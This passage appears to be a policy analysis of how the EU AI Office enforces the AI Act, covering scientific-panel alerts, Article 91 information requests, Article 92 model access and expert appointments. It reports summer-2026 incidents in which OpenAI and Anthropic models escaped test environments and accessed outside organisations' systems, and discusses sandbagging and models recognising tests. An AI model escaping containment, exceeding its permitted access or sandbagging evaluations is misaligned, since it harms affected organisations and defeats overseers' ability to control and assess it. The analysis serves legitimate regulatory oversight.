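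Training compute is also hard to establish. Outsiders can estimate it from a model's size and the amount of training data, but companies often keep both secret. In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter on this problem. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

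ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) proposed that the Commission improve the panel's access to company information by deleting the references to trade secrets from the rules on the panel's document requests. It argued that members already have a legal duty of professional secrecy. The Commission kept the references. ICCL's argument has some force, since only three members would see the documents, but their duty of secrecy would not protect the documents from hackers.

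The standard of suspicion partly makes up for these gaps, because the panel can send an alert on incomplete evidence and leave the AI Office to get the rest. This works well when outsiders can see signs of a problem. If the only evidence is inside the company, the panel may have no grounds for suspicion, and the case then depends on incident reports, whistleblowers and the AI Office's own questions.

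### Closing an alert without an explanation

Neither Article 90 nor the Panel Regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for documents, and it also reports those refusals to the AI Board. For alerts, it only has to tell the Board about the measures it takes. The member states on the Board would therefore learn that the Office had acted on an alert, but not necessarily that it had closed one.

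The public might learn even less, because the list of documents the secretariat must publish doesn't mention alerts. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The argument that an alert is a kind of opinion is weak, since the Panel Regulation treats alerts separately throughout.

ICCL criticised the draft because it set no deadline for the panel's requests and didn't require the AI Office to publish its decisions. It proposed a web page listing which requests the AI Office had granted or refused, and why. The Future of Life Institute wanted the secretariat to publish alerts without identifying the model or provider, and the AI Office to publish a summary of each decision. It argued that other scientists could then check the panel's reasoning, and that companies building on a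 model could prepare for its designation. The final text includes the deadlines but not these publication duties.

Confidentiality is sensible while a case is open. A public alert could show criminals what a model can do for them, or prompt a provider to alter its records before it receives a request for them. Removing names wouldn't always conceal the provider's identity, because so few companies make the most advanced models that a description of the facts could identify one of them.

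These reasons don't apply to an explanation that the AI Office gives only to the panel, whose members already have a duty to keep such information confidential. Members who learned why an alert had failed could correct a mistake or drop the matter. The AI Office could also publish a yearly count of alerts received and closed without revealing anything about a particular model. The current rules allow the AI Office to do both but don't require it to.

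### The comparison with financial regulation

The EU already has a stronger rule for warnings about the financial system. After the 2008 financial crisis, it set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to look for risks that could spread from one bank or market to the whole economy. The ESRB issues warnings, which describe a risk, and recommendations, which also propose a remedy and set a timeline for the response. It can't give orders to banks or governments.

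ESRB recommendations are subject to an "act or explain" mechanism, as the ESRB's *Recommendations* page calls it. The ESRB's founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires a body that receives a recommendation to tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done and to "substantiate any inaction". If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs Parliament and the Council in confidence. If the recommendation was public, Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present this finding.

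The ESRB decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation or warning. It must tell the recipients before publishing, and they may then publish a response. Parliament and the Council can learn of an unjustified refusal even when the public can't, so secrecy and accountability can coexist.

However, the duty to explain covers only recommendations, so a recipient can leave an ESRB warning unanswered without breaching that duty. A qualified alert is more like a warning than a recommendation, since it needn't propose a remedy. But the AI Office must decide on an alert within two weeks, so the panel's position is stronger on this point than the ESRB's when it issues a warning.

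The comparison still gives some support to a duty to explain. The ESRB can address recommendations about EU legislation to the Commission, which must then justify any inaction, as every other recipient must. The Commission would therefore have little reason to object in principle to explaining itself to 60 scientists it has chosen. An "act or explain" rule for alerts would also leave it as free to disagree with the scientists as it is now. The drawbacks would be some extra work for the AI Office and a greater risk that companies or campaigners would use its explanations against it in court.

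### No known alert by December 2026

No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, and the European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting doesn't mention one. The rules don't require alerts to be published, so the panel could still have sent one.

The panel's known contribution to enforcement was to supply questions for the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's loss-of-control incidents. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The AI Office was already investigating, so an alert would have added little beyond a deadline and a rapporteur.

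An alert might also have faced a legal objection. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The panel can send alerts only about general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes unreleased models still in research. If the Commission agreed that this exclusion applied to a model, even a unanimous alert about it would fail.

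## Information requests and dialogue before testing

The Commission will normally ask the provider for information before it tests a model, whether the case starts with a qualified alert or with the AI Office's own suspicion. Article 91 of the AI Act gives it the power to demand an answer. The Commission first used this power in August 2026, and by early December it had not announced using any stronger power.

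### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, such as the account of how they trained and tested a model. It can also demand "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. That could include raw test results, incident logs, internal messages or written answers to questions.

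The necessity requirement seems to apply only to the additional information. A provider probably can't refuse to hand over its technical documentation by arguing that the Commission doesn't need it, but it could dispute the need for other information, such as its plans for models it hasn't yet trained. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk may have no technical documentation to hand over, but the Commission can still question them about copyright and training data.

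The additional information must also concern compliance, and a model can be dangerous even if its provider has broken no rule. This makes little difference for a model with systemic risk, because its provider has a duty to assess and reduce such risks, and almost any question about a danger also concerns that duty. For a less advanced model, the Commission would find it harder to justify questions about dangerous capabilities unless it suspected that the provider should have reported the model as posing systemic risk.

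Requests on the scientific panel's behalf need not concern compliance, because they serve the panel's own tasks, such as developing test methods. National authorities can also ask the AI Office to request information they need for their own supervision, according to the European Commission's FAQ on its guidelines.

Article 91 applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it to compel answers from a cloud company, an outside tester or the victim of an incident, although any of them may choose to help. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can also require information from other businesses likely to know about a suspected infringement. This limit on Article 91 could matter if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, because the victim may have the best logs of what the agent did.

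A request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- what information the Commission wants;
- the deadline, for which Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The provider or its representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people who can legally act for it must answer. Lawyers may reply on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible for the answer, so a provider can't escape a fine by blaming its law firm for an omission.

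### Simple requests and binding decisions

Under some other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act and the competition rules, the Commission can seek information through a simple request or a formal decision. A company can be fined for giving a false answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. A decision obliges the company to answer, and the company can challenge it in court.

The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Article 91 mentions only a "request", and the list of what it must contain closely resembles the list for simple requests in the Digital Services Act. But the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A request under the AI Act therefore has the form of a simple request but much of the force of a decision. Before the powers began, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen similarly said that requests for information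 and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" from August 2026, according to Agence Europe.

The Commission's own terms are confusing, however. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company that knows the phrase from competition cases might conclude that it need not reply, which would be a risky reading of the AI Act. The Panel Regulation, by contrast, refers to a Commission decision when the request comes from the scientific panel. The Evaluation Regulation doesn't settle this, since it requires a decision for access to a model but doesn't cover ordinary information requests. The label could matter if a provider went to court, because companies can normally challenge only measures that bind them.

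### When the answers are insufficient

Article 92 allows a compliance evaluation only "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". This condition doesn't apply to systemic-risk evaluations. The Act doesn't define "insufficient" or specify who must prove it.

The AI Office can most easily justify a test when a provider doesn't answer or leaves out part of what the Commission requested, because the information is then insufficient. A provider therefore can't prevent a test by withholding information. The AI Office could also point to contradictions, for example if a provider's answer conflicted with its published safety report or with outside researchers' results.

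It is harder to decide whether information is insufficient when the provider has answered completely and honestly. Suppose a provider replies that its safeguards stop 98 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and supplies the test questions and results. All the questions are in English, and each conversation is one message long. The documents can't show whether the safeguards also work in Polish or after an hour of conversation, and the provider may not know either. If the AI Office needs to know this to judge whether the provider tested its model adequately, it could reasonably call the information insufficient, even though the provider has withheld nothing.

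The wording supports this reading because the condition concerns the information, not the provider's behaviour. The provider might object, with some justification, that the AI Office should have asked it to run the missing tests itself, since EU authorities must generally choose the less burdensome of two equally suitable measures. But tests by the provider are not equally suitable when the AI Office has reason to doubt the provider's testing, and Article 91 doesn't clearly oblige a provider to produce new results. One precise follow-up request would probably be enough to show that documents couldn't settle the question.

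The AI Office would have to justify a request for access to a model in writing. According to the European Commission's text of Article 92, the request must state its "purpose and reasons", whereas a request for information need only state its purpose. For a compliance test, the reasons should include what the AI Office asked, what it received and what remained unclear. If the AI Office asks vague questions in its first letter, it will therefore have trouble justifying a test later, because it can't easily object to vague answers.

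Documents that a provider volunteers don't seem to count as information gathered under Article 91, so the AI Office should make at least one formal request before a compliance test, even if the provider has already sent hundreds of pages. The request adds a few weeks, but it gives the provider a clear warning and makes it liable for false answers.

For the most advanced models, the AI Office can avoid the argument by citing systemic risk as its ground. It may still prefer to request documents first, because they are easier to obtain than test results and can show testers which version to examine, what the provider has already tried and where the safeguards are weak. The systemic-risk ground also has limits. If the AI Office used it to obtain access and then examined the provider's copyright policy, the provider could object that the test had gone beyond its stated purpose.

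### Structured dialogue

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a request for information and before it requests access to the model. In both cases the Act leaves the choice to the AI Office, so the provider has no right to a dialogue.

Article 91 doesn't say what a dialogue before an information request should cover. Article 92 is more specific about talks before access. Their purpose is to gather more information about:

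- the provider's internal testing of the model;
- its internal safeguards for preventing systemic risks;
- other internal procedures and measures that reduce those risks.

The AI Office can use talks with a company to learn what records exist, what the company calls them and which employees understand them. It can then ask for a particular set of test logs instead of "all relevant documents", and get a usable answer sooner. Before a test, it can find out whether the company has already run the experiment the Office has in mind. If the results are convincing, the test may be unnecessary.

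Dialogue gives the provider a chance to correct misunderstandings and argue for a narrower request, especially where the information would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The provider may also fix a problem before the Commission takes a formal step. But it reveals more about its weaknesses, and nothing in Articles 91 and 92 prevents the AI Office from using what it learns to write harder questions.

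Dialogue also has drawbacks for the regulator. A provider that expects a test has time to prepare for it, and long talks can postpone a formal request with a deadline. The Act sets no time limit for a dialogue and doesn't require anyone to publish its results. The fines for misleading answers apply to answers to formal requests, so they probably don't cover what a provider's staff say in a meeting. Dialogue is therefore best suited to finding out what to ask. If the Commission intends to rely on a statement, it should have the provider repeat it in reply to a formal request.

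The technical compliance dialogues of the Commission's first year, a period Mätzler describes as very cooperative, came before the powers in Articles 91 and 92 began, so they were not structured dialogues in the Act's sense. They did, however, influence the first requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with the news outlet Euractiv, reports Virkkunen's explanation that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Cooperation can thus spare a company a formal request. This understandably saves staff time, but it leaves the Commission with formal answers from some companies and only informal ones from their competitors.

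### The first requests, from August 2026

Press reports disagree about when the first requests went out and how many companies received them. Mätzler, who as a representative of providers is well placed to know, gives the date as 24 August. Two days later, Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates the Commission's statement to 1 September, and other outlets reported the requests later still. The later dates are probably those of public statements, not new letters.

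AFP and Borak present the figure of more than 30 companies as the total, while Nemko Digital applies it to a separate set of requests about copyright. Nemko Digital says only selected developers of the most advanced models received the questions about security, which largely agrees with Mätzler's account of extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Most likely, more than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright, and a smaller number, which the Commission hasn't disclosed, also had to answer questions about safety.

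| Subject | Recipients | What the Commission wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | More than 30 companies | How they comply with EU copyright rules, including the public summary of training content |
| Security | Some developers of the most advanced models | How they protect models and hardware, including against theft by people or by other AI systems |
| External evaluators | The same developers | What access outside testers get, and what the company does about their safety recommendations |
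| Monitoring | The same developers | How they monitor the use of a model after its release |

The security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of Virkkunen's remarks to the scientific panel on 9 October.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied when it published the interview. Mätzler takes the letters to mean that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

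The questions about external evaluators are especially relevant to testing. An external evaluator works under terms the provider has agreed to, and may see only part of the model or have only a few days to test it. If a company's answers showed that it gave its testers little access or ignored their advice, the AI Office would have less reason to accept their results instead of running its own test. The AI Office could also learn from the answers what kinds of access are already workable, which would make it harder for a company to claim that it can't give the Commission the same.

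### The OpenAI and Anthropic case

The best-known requests concern two sets of incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to The Next Web, the models had reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software that the company didn't know about. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls and downloaded four private collections of code. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

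Faisal reports that Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs for similar events and found three escapes, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with a partner. Anthropic attributed the models' internet access to a misunderstanding with that partner. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, informed the partner and the three organisations on 27 July, and made the incidents public on 30 July.

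Foo (2026) reported that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before its powers began. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required one. On 1 September, according to AFP, the Commission's spokesman said it was in close contact with the companies but gave no details of the discussions.

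The companies also volunteered documents to the AI Office. It judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. To run a compliance test under Article 92 on the ground of insufficient information, the AI Office would still have to find the answers to those requests insufficient, because its earlier judgment covered only volunteered documents.

The date of these requests is uncertain. Faisal gives 14 October, but that is the day Virkkunen mentioned the AI Office's requests in a speech in Dublin. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says only that they went out in October. In Dublin, Virkkunen named no companies and listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports. The August letters covered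 the same subjects, so the press may have merged two rounds of questions, a general one in August and one in the autumn about the incidents. Uuk wrote in November that the Commission had requested "additional information" from the two companies, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that both had received the August letters.

The scientific panel contributed to the autumn questions, which were more pointed. These covered every breach of containment, any effects in the EU, later changes in safety practices and the difficulty of monitoring new models.

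A complete list of breaches would let the AI Office check whether the incidents that became public were exceptions. Virkkunen had cited more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents at leading AI developers in 2026, according to Faisal. The Commission could therefore check whether a company's reply left out any incidents it already knew about.

The question about effects in the EU matters because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of harm there. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote in their open letter that AI systems had attacked European IT systems, while the Commission was still asking the companies whether this had happened. An answer could also help the Commission respond to lawyers who doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing.

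The changes in safety practices bear on whether the companies comply now. A company that has since isolated its test environments properly may need no further order, even if its earlier precautions were poor. The question about monitoring is more about the future, since better containment is less reassuring if the company can't tell what a model is doing inside it. This question is also probably the hardest to settle from documents. The companies can describe their monitoring methods and report how often these catch misbehaviour, but the AI Office would need access to the models to check the figures.

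Both companies had replied by early December, but neither they nor the Commission had published the replies. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing what it had received. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip to January. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

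Such proceedings wouldn't require a test. The Evaluation Regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, says the Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, but doesn't have to use all of them. Logs and internal risk assessments are better evidence about the events of July than a new test, which can't show what precautions a company took at the time. The Commission could reopen the proceedings if it had closed them because of a reply that later proved incomplete or misleading.

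The open letter urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. An evaluation would be most useful for showing whether current models still try to escape and whether the companies' monitoring would detect such attempts. The AI Office could investigate this as a systemic risk without first finding fault with the companies' replies, provided the models are on the EU market and in the systemic-risk class.

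## Getting access to the model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a provider's model to evaluate it. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any use of this power. The EU did obtain access to some restricted models that year, but through negotiation and for its cybersecurity agency.

### From the AI Board to the access decision

Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before an evaluation but sets no form or deadline, so the AI Office could presumably write to the members and give them a few days to reply. The Board doesn't meet often. According to Uuk, it met on 18 November 2026 and should meet again in early March, so waiting for a meeting would delay an evaluation that became urgent in December by about three months.

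The Commission then requests access. Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The European Commission's Evaluation Regulation treats the request as a formal decision, the access decision, which must also specify:

- the technical means and tools, such as an API or a login to the provider's servers;
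- the components, such as the weights or a filter that screens answers;
- the conditions, including the time limit for opening the model.

For example, an access decision might order a company to give four testers access to a version of its model without safeguards, through a separate API, within ten working days and for two months. The "time limit" in the Regulation would be the ten days, not the two months of access. The Regulation sets no minimum or maximum for either period.

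The provider must give access to the model "without undue delay" and within the time limit, so a company that can do so the same day shouldn't wait until the tenth day. A provider that needs more time can request an extension before the limit expires, but it must give reasons. The Commission considers whether the extra time would harm the investigation.

The provider or its representative in the EU must give access to the model. For a company, the people legally authorised to represent it must do this. Article 91 allows lawyers to answer an information request for their client, but Article 92 has no such rule for access. This makes sense because a law firm can't provide access to its client's servers. A representative in the EU often can't either, so engineers at a foreign company's headquarters will usually have to provide it.

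### What an evaluator can learn with each kind of access

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that testers who can only query a model miss problems they could find with its weights, its code and the developer's records. METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model, cited by Uuk (2026) in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, support this argument. METR warned that its tests could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, and METR lacked information about the model that it needed to interpret the results. Uuk adds that, according to a January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators are still typically limited to an API.

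The Evaluation Regulation names six kinds of access, of which an API is the most limited. Testers can use an API to send thousands of prompts and record the answers, which is enough to measure what the released product does for its users, including whether a disguised request gets past its safeguards. But when the model fails a task, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill, refused, or had its answer blocked by a separate filter. The security risk is mostly in the answers, since a test of hacking skills can produce working attack code that testers must store safely. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer and internet companies, accepted API access as the preferred method when documents are insufficient, but wanted stricter conditions for anything beyond it.

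The Regulation doesn't define "internal access". It most naturally means access to the versions and tools that only the provider's staff use, such as a version of the model that the provider has not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. Uuk asked the Commission to clarify that it can test a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose the version without safeguards completes 60 per cent of a set of simulated cyberattacks and the released version completes 1 per cent. The higher figure indicates how much harm is possible if someone defeats the safeguards, and the lower figure indicates how well the safeguards work against the methods the testers tried. Testers who had only the released version might conclude that the model was bad at hacking. The objection is that criminals would most like to steal the version without safeguards. The provider can limit this risk by keeping that version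 on its own servers and letting the testers connect to it, as its staff do.

Besides APIs, the only means of access that Article 92 names is source code, the programs that train and run the model. The model's abilities are in its weights, so the code reveals little about what the model can do. It is more useful for checking how the provider built and released the model, for instance which behaviour the training rewarded, or whether a filter checks every answer or only those in the chatbot. Providers worry about their trade secrets, and attackers could search stolen code for flaws. Testers seldom need their own copy, so they can reduce both risks by reading the code on the provider's premises.

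With access to the weights, testers can do much more:

- They can retrain the model briefly. If its score jumps after training that was too short to teach it the skill, it probably had the skill already and was sandbagging or refusing.
- They can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. A program can use these to find wording that defeats the safeguards much faster than by trial and error.
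- They can examine activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer, for signs that it has recognised a test.

Weights are also the most dangerous thing to have stolen. Whoever copies them can keep the model for good and remove its safeguards by retraining it. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Every additional copy gives thieves another place to attack, and the Commission's computers may be easier to break into than the provider's.

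Testers can use the weights without taking a copy by sending their experiments to the provider's machines and receiving only the results. The Regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission would struggle to justify taking a copy if remote work were enough. If the provider has already published the weights, the objection to taking a copy no longer applies.

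The hosting infrastructure is the hardware and software on which the model runs. Testers who inspect it can check whether the provider protects the weights against theft, whether customers receive the same version as the testers, and whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet. The last check would have been more relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026 than prompting the models, because in both cases the models had reached the internet.

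A description of a company's defences would help an attacker, and the servers may hold customers' conversations. The Commission could deal with both problems through supervised inspections that exclude customer data. Renting servers also complicates access. Many developers rent from a cloud company, which has no duties under Article 92 unless it is the provider. The developer would then have to arrange access with the cloud company.

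The last of the six is access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The state includes the text the model is working with, its settings and its activations. With this access, testers could pause an AI agent halfway through a task, change an instruction in its memory and watch what it does next. They could also weaken the internal activity associated with the model recognising that it is being tested. If the model then behaved worse, its ordinary test results were probably too favourable. Anyone who can change the state can also disable safeguards, and a mistake on a live server could affect customers. Using a separate copy that serves no customers would contain most of this risk.

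### Access at the level of employees

The Commission can also demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and further access if the evaluation needs it. The Commission doesn't have to predict what tools companies will build, because if a company's engineers get a new program for reading a model's activations, the testers can ask to use it too. "All levels" also covers permissions that only a handful of senior engineers have.

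CCIA Europe objected that this goes far beyond comparable EU laws and would set a dangerous precedent. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes a different complaint from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, which called the standard "inconsistent" and "provider-dependent". The standard would indeed seem to require more access from a company that lets hundreds of staff work with the weights than from one that lets nobody. This matters less in the final text, because the Commission can ask for more access than any employee has.

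The security concern is that outside testers with the same permissions as employees would be new targets for spies, without the vetting and device monitoring that companies apply to their employees. Testers could accept the same precautions, such as using a company laptop and getting a second person's approval for sensitive steps. They would also seldom need the highest permissions for the whole evaluation.

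### Speed and other constraints

The access decision may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (the amount of text it can process in a given time).

Latency matters most for agents, because each step they take depends on the one before. Over 1,000 steps, a delay of 30 seconds per step adds more than eight hours to a task, while a delay of two seconds adds about 33 minutes. Running many copies at once doesn't make a single task faster.

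Throughput limits how many tasks the testers can run. Running 500 tasks ten times each, at two million tokens per attempt, would take ten billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second, the evaluation would last about 116 days. At 50,000, it would last a little over two days. A provider could therefore comply with every other part of an access decision and still make the evaluation useless by giving the testers a slow connection.

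High throughput creates a security risk, because someone who stole the testers' password could collect millions of answers and train a rival model on them. To reduce this risk, the provider could accept connections only from the testers' own computers and close the account when the evaluation ends. The provider might also complain about the cost, since the same chips could be serving customers. The Commission should therefore set the throughput according to the planned tests rather than ask for the maximum.

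Under a more general rule in Article 2, the provider must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. An obvious technical constraint is an automatic system that suspends accounts for asking about malware, which would lock out anyone testing for cyber risks. "Other constraints" could include a contract that forbids testers to share results with the Commission, or a rule that they work only while a company employee is free to watch them. The word "materially" allows security measures that are merely inconvenient. A provider could insist on a secure room, for example, but probably not on one available for only an hour a week.

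### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable logs that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The provider will know from the access decision that an evaluation is coming and what its purpose is, but without logs it would not learn the actual questions. Uuk welcomed this power because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. For instance, it could add a filter for exactly the requests the testers had used, and the model would then pass a second round without being any safer.

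CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop the power to have logs switched off. It argued that providers need logs to protect models with systemic risk, as Article 55 of the Act requires, and that switching logs off could also breach data protection or financial rules. The events of summer 2026 strengthen this argument, because Anthropic discovered its models' escapes by searching its records of past tests.

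However, the testers can keep their own logs, so the provider's need not be the only record. Most security logs also lack the information that would spoil a test. A provider can record who connected, when, and how much data left its servers without recording the prompts and answers. The Commission may disable logs only as far as necessary, so it should normally leave these security logs running. CCIA Europe itself suggested running the tests in a "controlled evaluation environment", a separate and secure place, to keep the logs and still protect confidentiality. This would work if the provider's staff could not read the logs until the evaluation was over.

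### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft of the Evaluation Regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The changes it then made to the rules on access went in both directions:

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 | Comments on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limit | No general limit | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives | AI & Partners and CCIA Europe asked for a stricter limit |
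| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not the maximum | Both groups objected to it |
| Time limit | "Timely and effective" access | The decision must set a time limit, and the provider must not delay unduly | CCIA Europe asked for a stated period |
| Speed | Apparently no rule | The decision may set minimum requirements | Neither CCIA Europe nor Uuk asked for this |
| Constraints | Apparently no rule | The provider must prevent constraints that materially impede the evaluation | Neither CCIA Europe nor Uuk asked for this |
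| Logs | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" | CCIA Europe wanted to delete the power; Uuk supported it |
| Real-time data | The Commission chooses the method | The same, but it may first invite the provider's proposals | CCIA Europe asked for consultation |

The rules on speed and constraints are probably new, since neither PPC Land nor dig.watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* mentions them when describing the draft. They make the Commission's power considerably more useful, because a provider can obstruct a test without openly refusing access.

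The Commission chose the word "appropriate", which is looser than what industry had asked for. AI & Partners had proposed limiting access to what is "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", and BSA (2026), a software industry group, had also stressed proportionality. The difference may be small in practice, because EU authorities must act proportionately anyway, and Article 78 of the Act limits them to data that are strictly necessary.

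The Commission also rejected CCIA Europe's view that access should be a last resort. This was the right choice for evaluations of systemic risk, because the Act lets the AI Office start one without first finding that documents are insufficient. AI & Partners complained that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The final rules on access still contain no such procedure, although a provider can ask for more time and object to the choice of expert.

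The final text doesn't include everything Uuk asked for either. It doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but it requires access to "all the elements" of the model that are necessary for the evaluation. The Commission could rely on this to demand such a version when it wants to measure dangerous capabilities. Uuk also wanted evaluation periods to match the model's complexity and risk, with a right for the Commission to extend them. The Regulation leaves the length of each evaluation to the access decision, so the Commission could still give its testers too little time if it is in a hurry.

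### Access by agreement

Companies sometimes voluntarily let outsiders see a great deal. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked from the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR couldn't have reached this conclusion by prompting a released model. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

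Under an access decision, the company could not choose whether to admit testers, what they investigated or when they left. But the public might learn no more than it did from METR, which published its estimate and disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence. The Commission, too, must protect business secrets, and the Evaluation Regulation doesn't require it to publish evaluation results, although Uuk had asked for published summaries.

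In the EU's best-known case of voluntary access, Anthropic let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test Claude Mythos 5. The model has strong hacking skills, and Anthropic released it in June 2026 only to approved partners. A Commission spokesman announced on 10 September that ENISA had received access and was testing the model. According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), ENISA had earlier received access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

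Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access three months after the approved partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the negotiations took five months. If both are right, the talks began before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and probably concerned an earlier Mythos model at first. An access decision could have set a much shorter time limit, but the Commission had no power to adopt one until 2 August, when most of this time had passed. The delay therefore mostly shows the EU's position before it had that power.

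ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and its tests are not an evaluation under Article 92. The spokesman didn't mention any access for the AI Office, and no other announcement by early December indicated that the Office had obtained Mythos 5 for its own tests.

No access decision had become public by then either. Even in the OpenAI and Anthropic case, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information. The AI Office would have had to consult the AI Board about an evaluation first, and Uuk's summary of the Board's November meeting doesn't mention such a consultation. The Commission doesn't have to publish access decisions, so it could have adopted one confidentially against another provider, but there is no sign that it did.

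Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. An access decision must concern a particular model and give reasons for a particular evaluation, so it would be a poor basis for a permanent team. A permanent team would require either the companies' agreement or a change in EU law.

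Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because providers also decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without prescribing how providers must make them. Testers can't learn from a model's weights why its developer stopped testing when it did, but the AI Office can ask the provider in a request for information.

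## Appointing independent experts

The AI Office is recruiting its own testers, whose tasks may include developing evaluation tools and running evaluations, according to EU Careers (2026). Article 92(2) of the AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. These experts can be people or organisations, but they must meet the same conditions as members of the scientific panel: expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

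### Three ways to find an expert

Under Article 4 of the European Commission's Evaluation Regulation, the Commission can:

- publish a call for applicants, which it may also use to build a standing list and later pick experts from it without another selection procedure;
- appoint members of the scientific panel directly;
- buy the work through public procurement under the EU's Financial Regulation.

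A new call or tender can take many months. The Commission appointed the scientific panel almost a year after it opened the call for members. In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, SamuelK (2025) urged AI safety organisations in July 2025 to bid for an AI Office tender. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that won part of the tender, started work in January 2026. A standing list would let the Commission appoint experts faster, but the Commission does not appear to have opened a call for one by early December 2026.

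For now, panel members are therefore the quickest choice. But they are individuals, most of them with university jobs, and a large evaluation may need a team of engineers and secure computers. A member who had voted for a qualified alert would also be testing their own suspicion. Article 4 doesn't forbid this, but the Commission would be wise to choose someone who took no part in the alert, because the provider would probably raise this conflict in court.

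### The independence test

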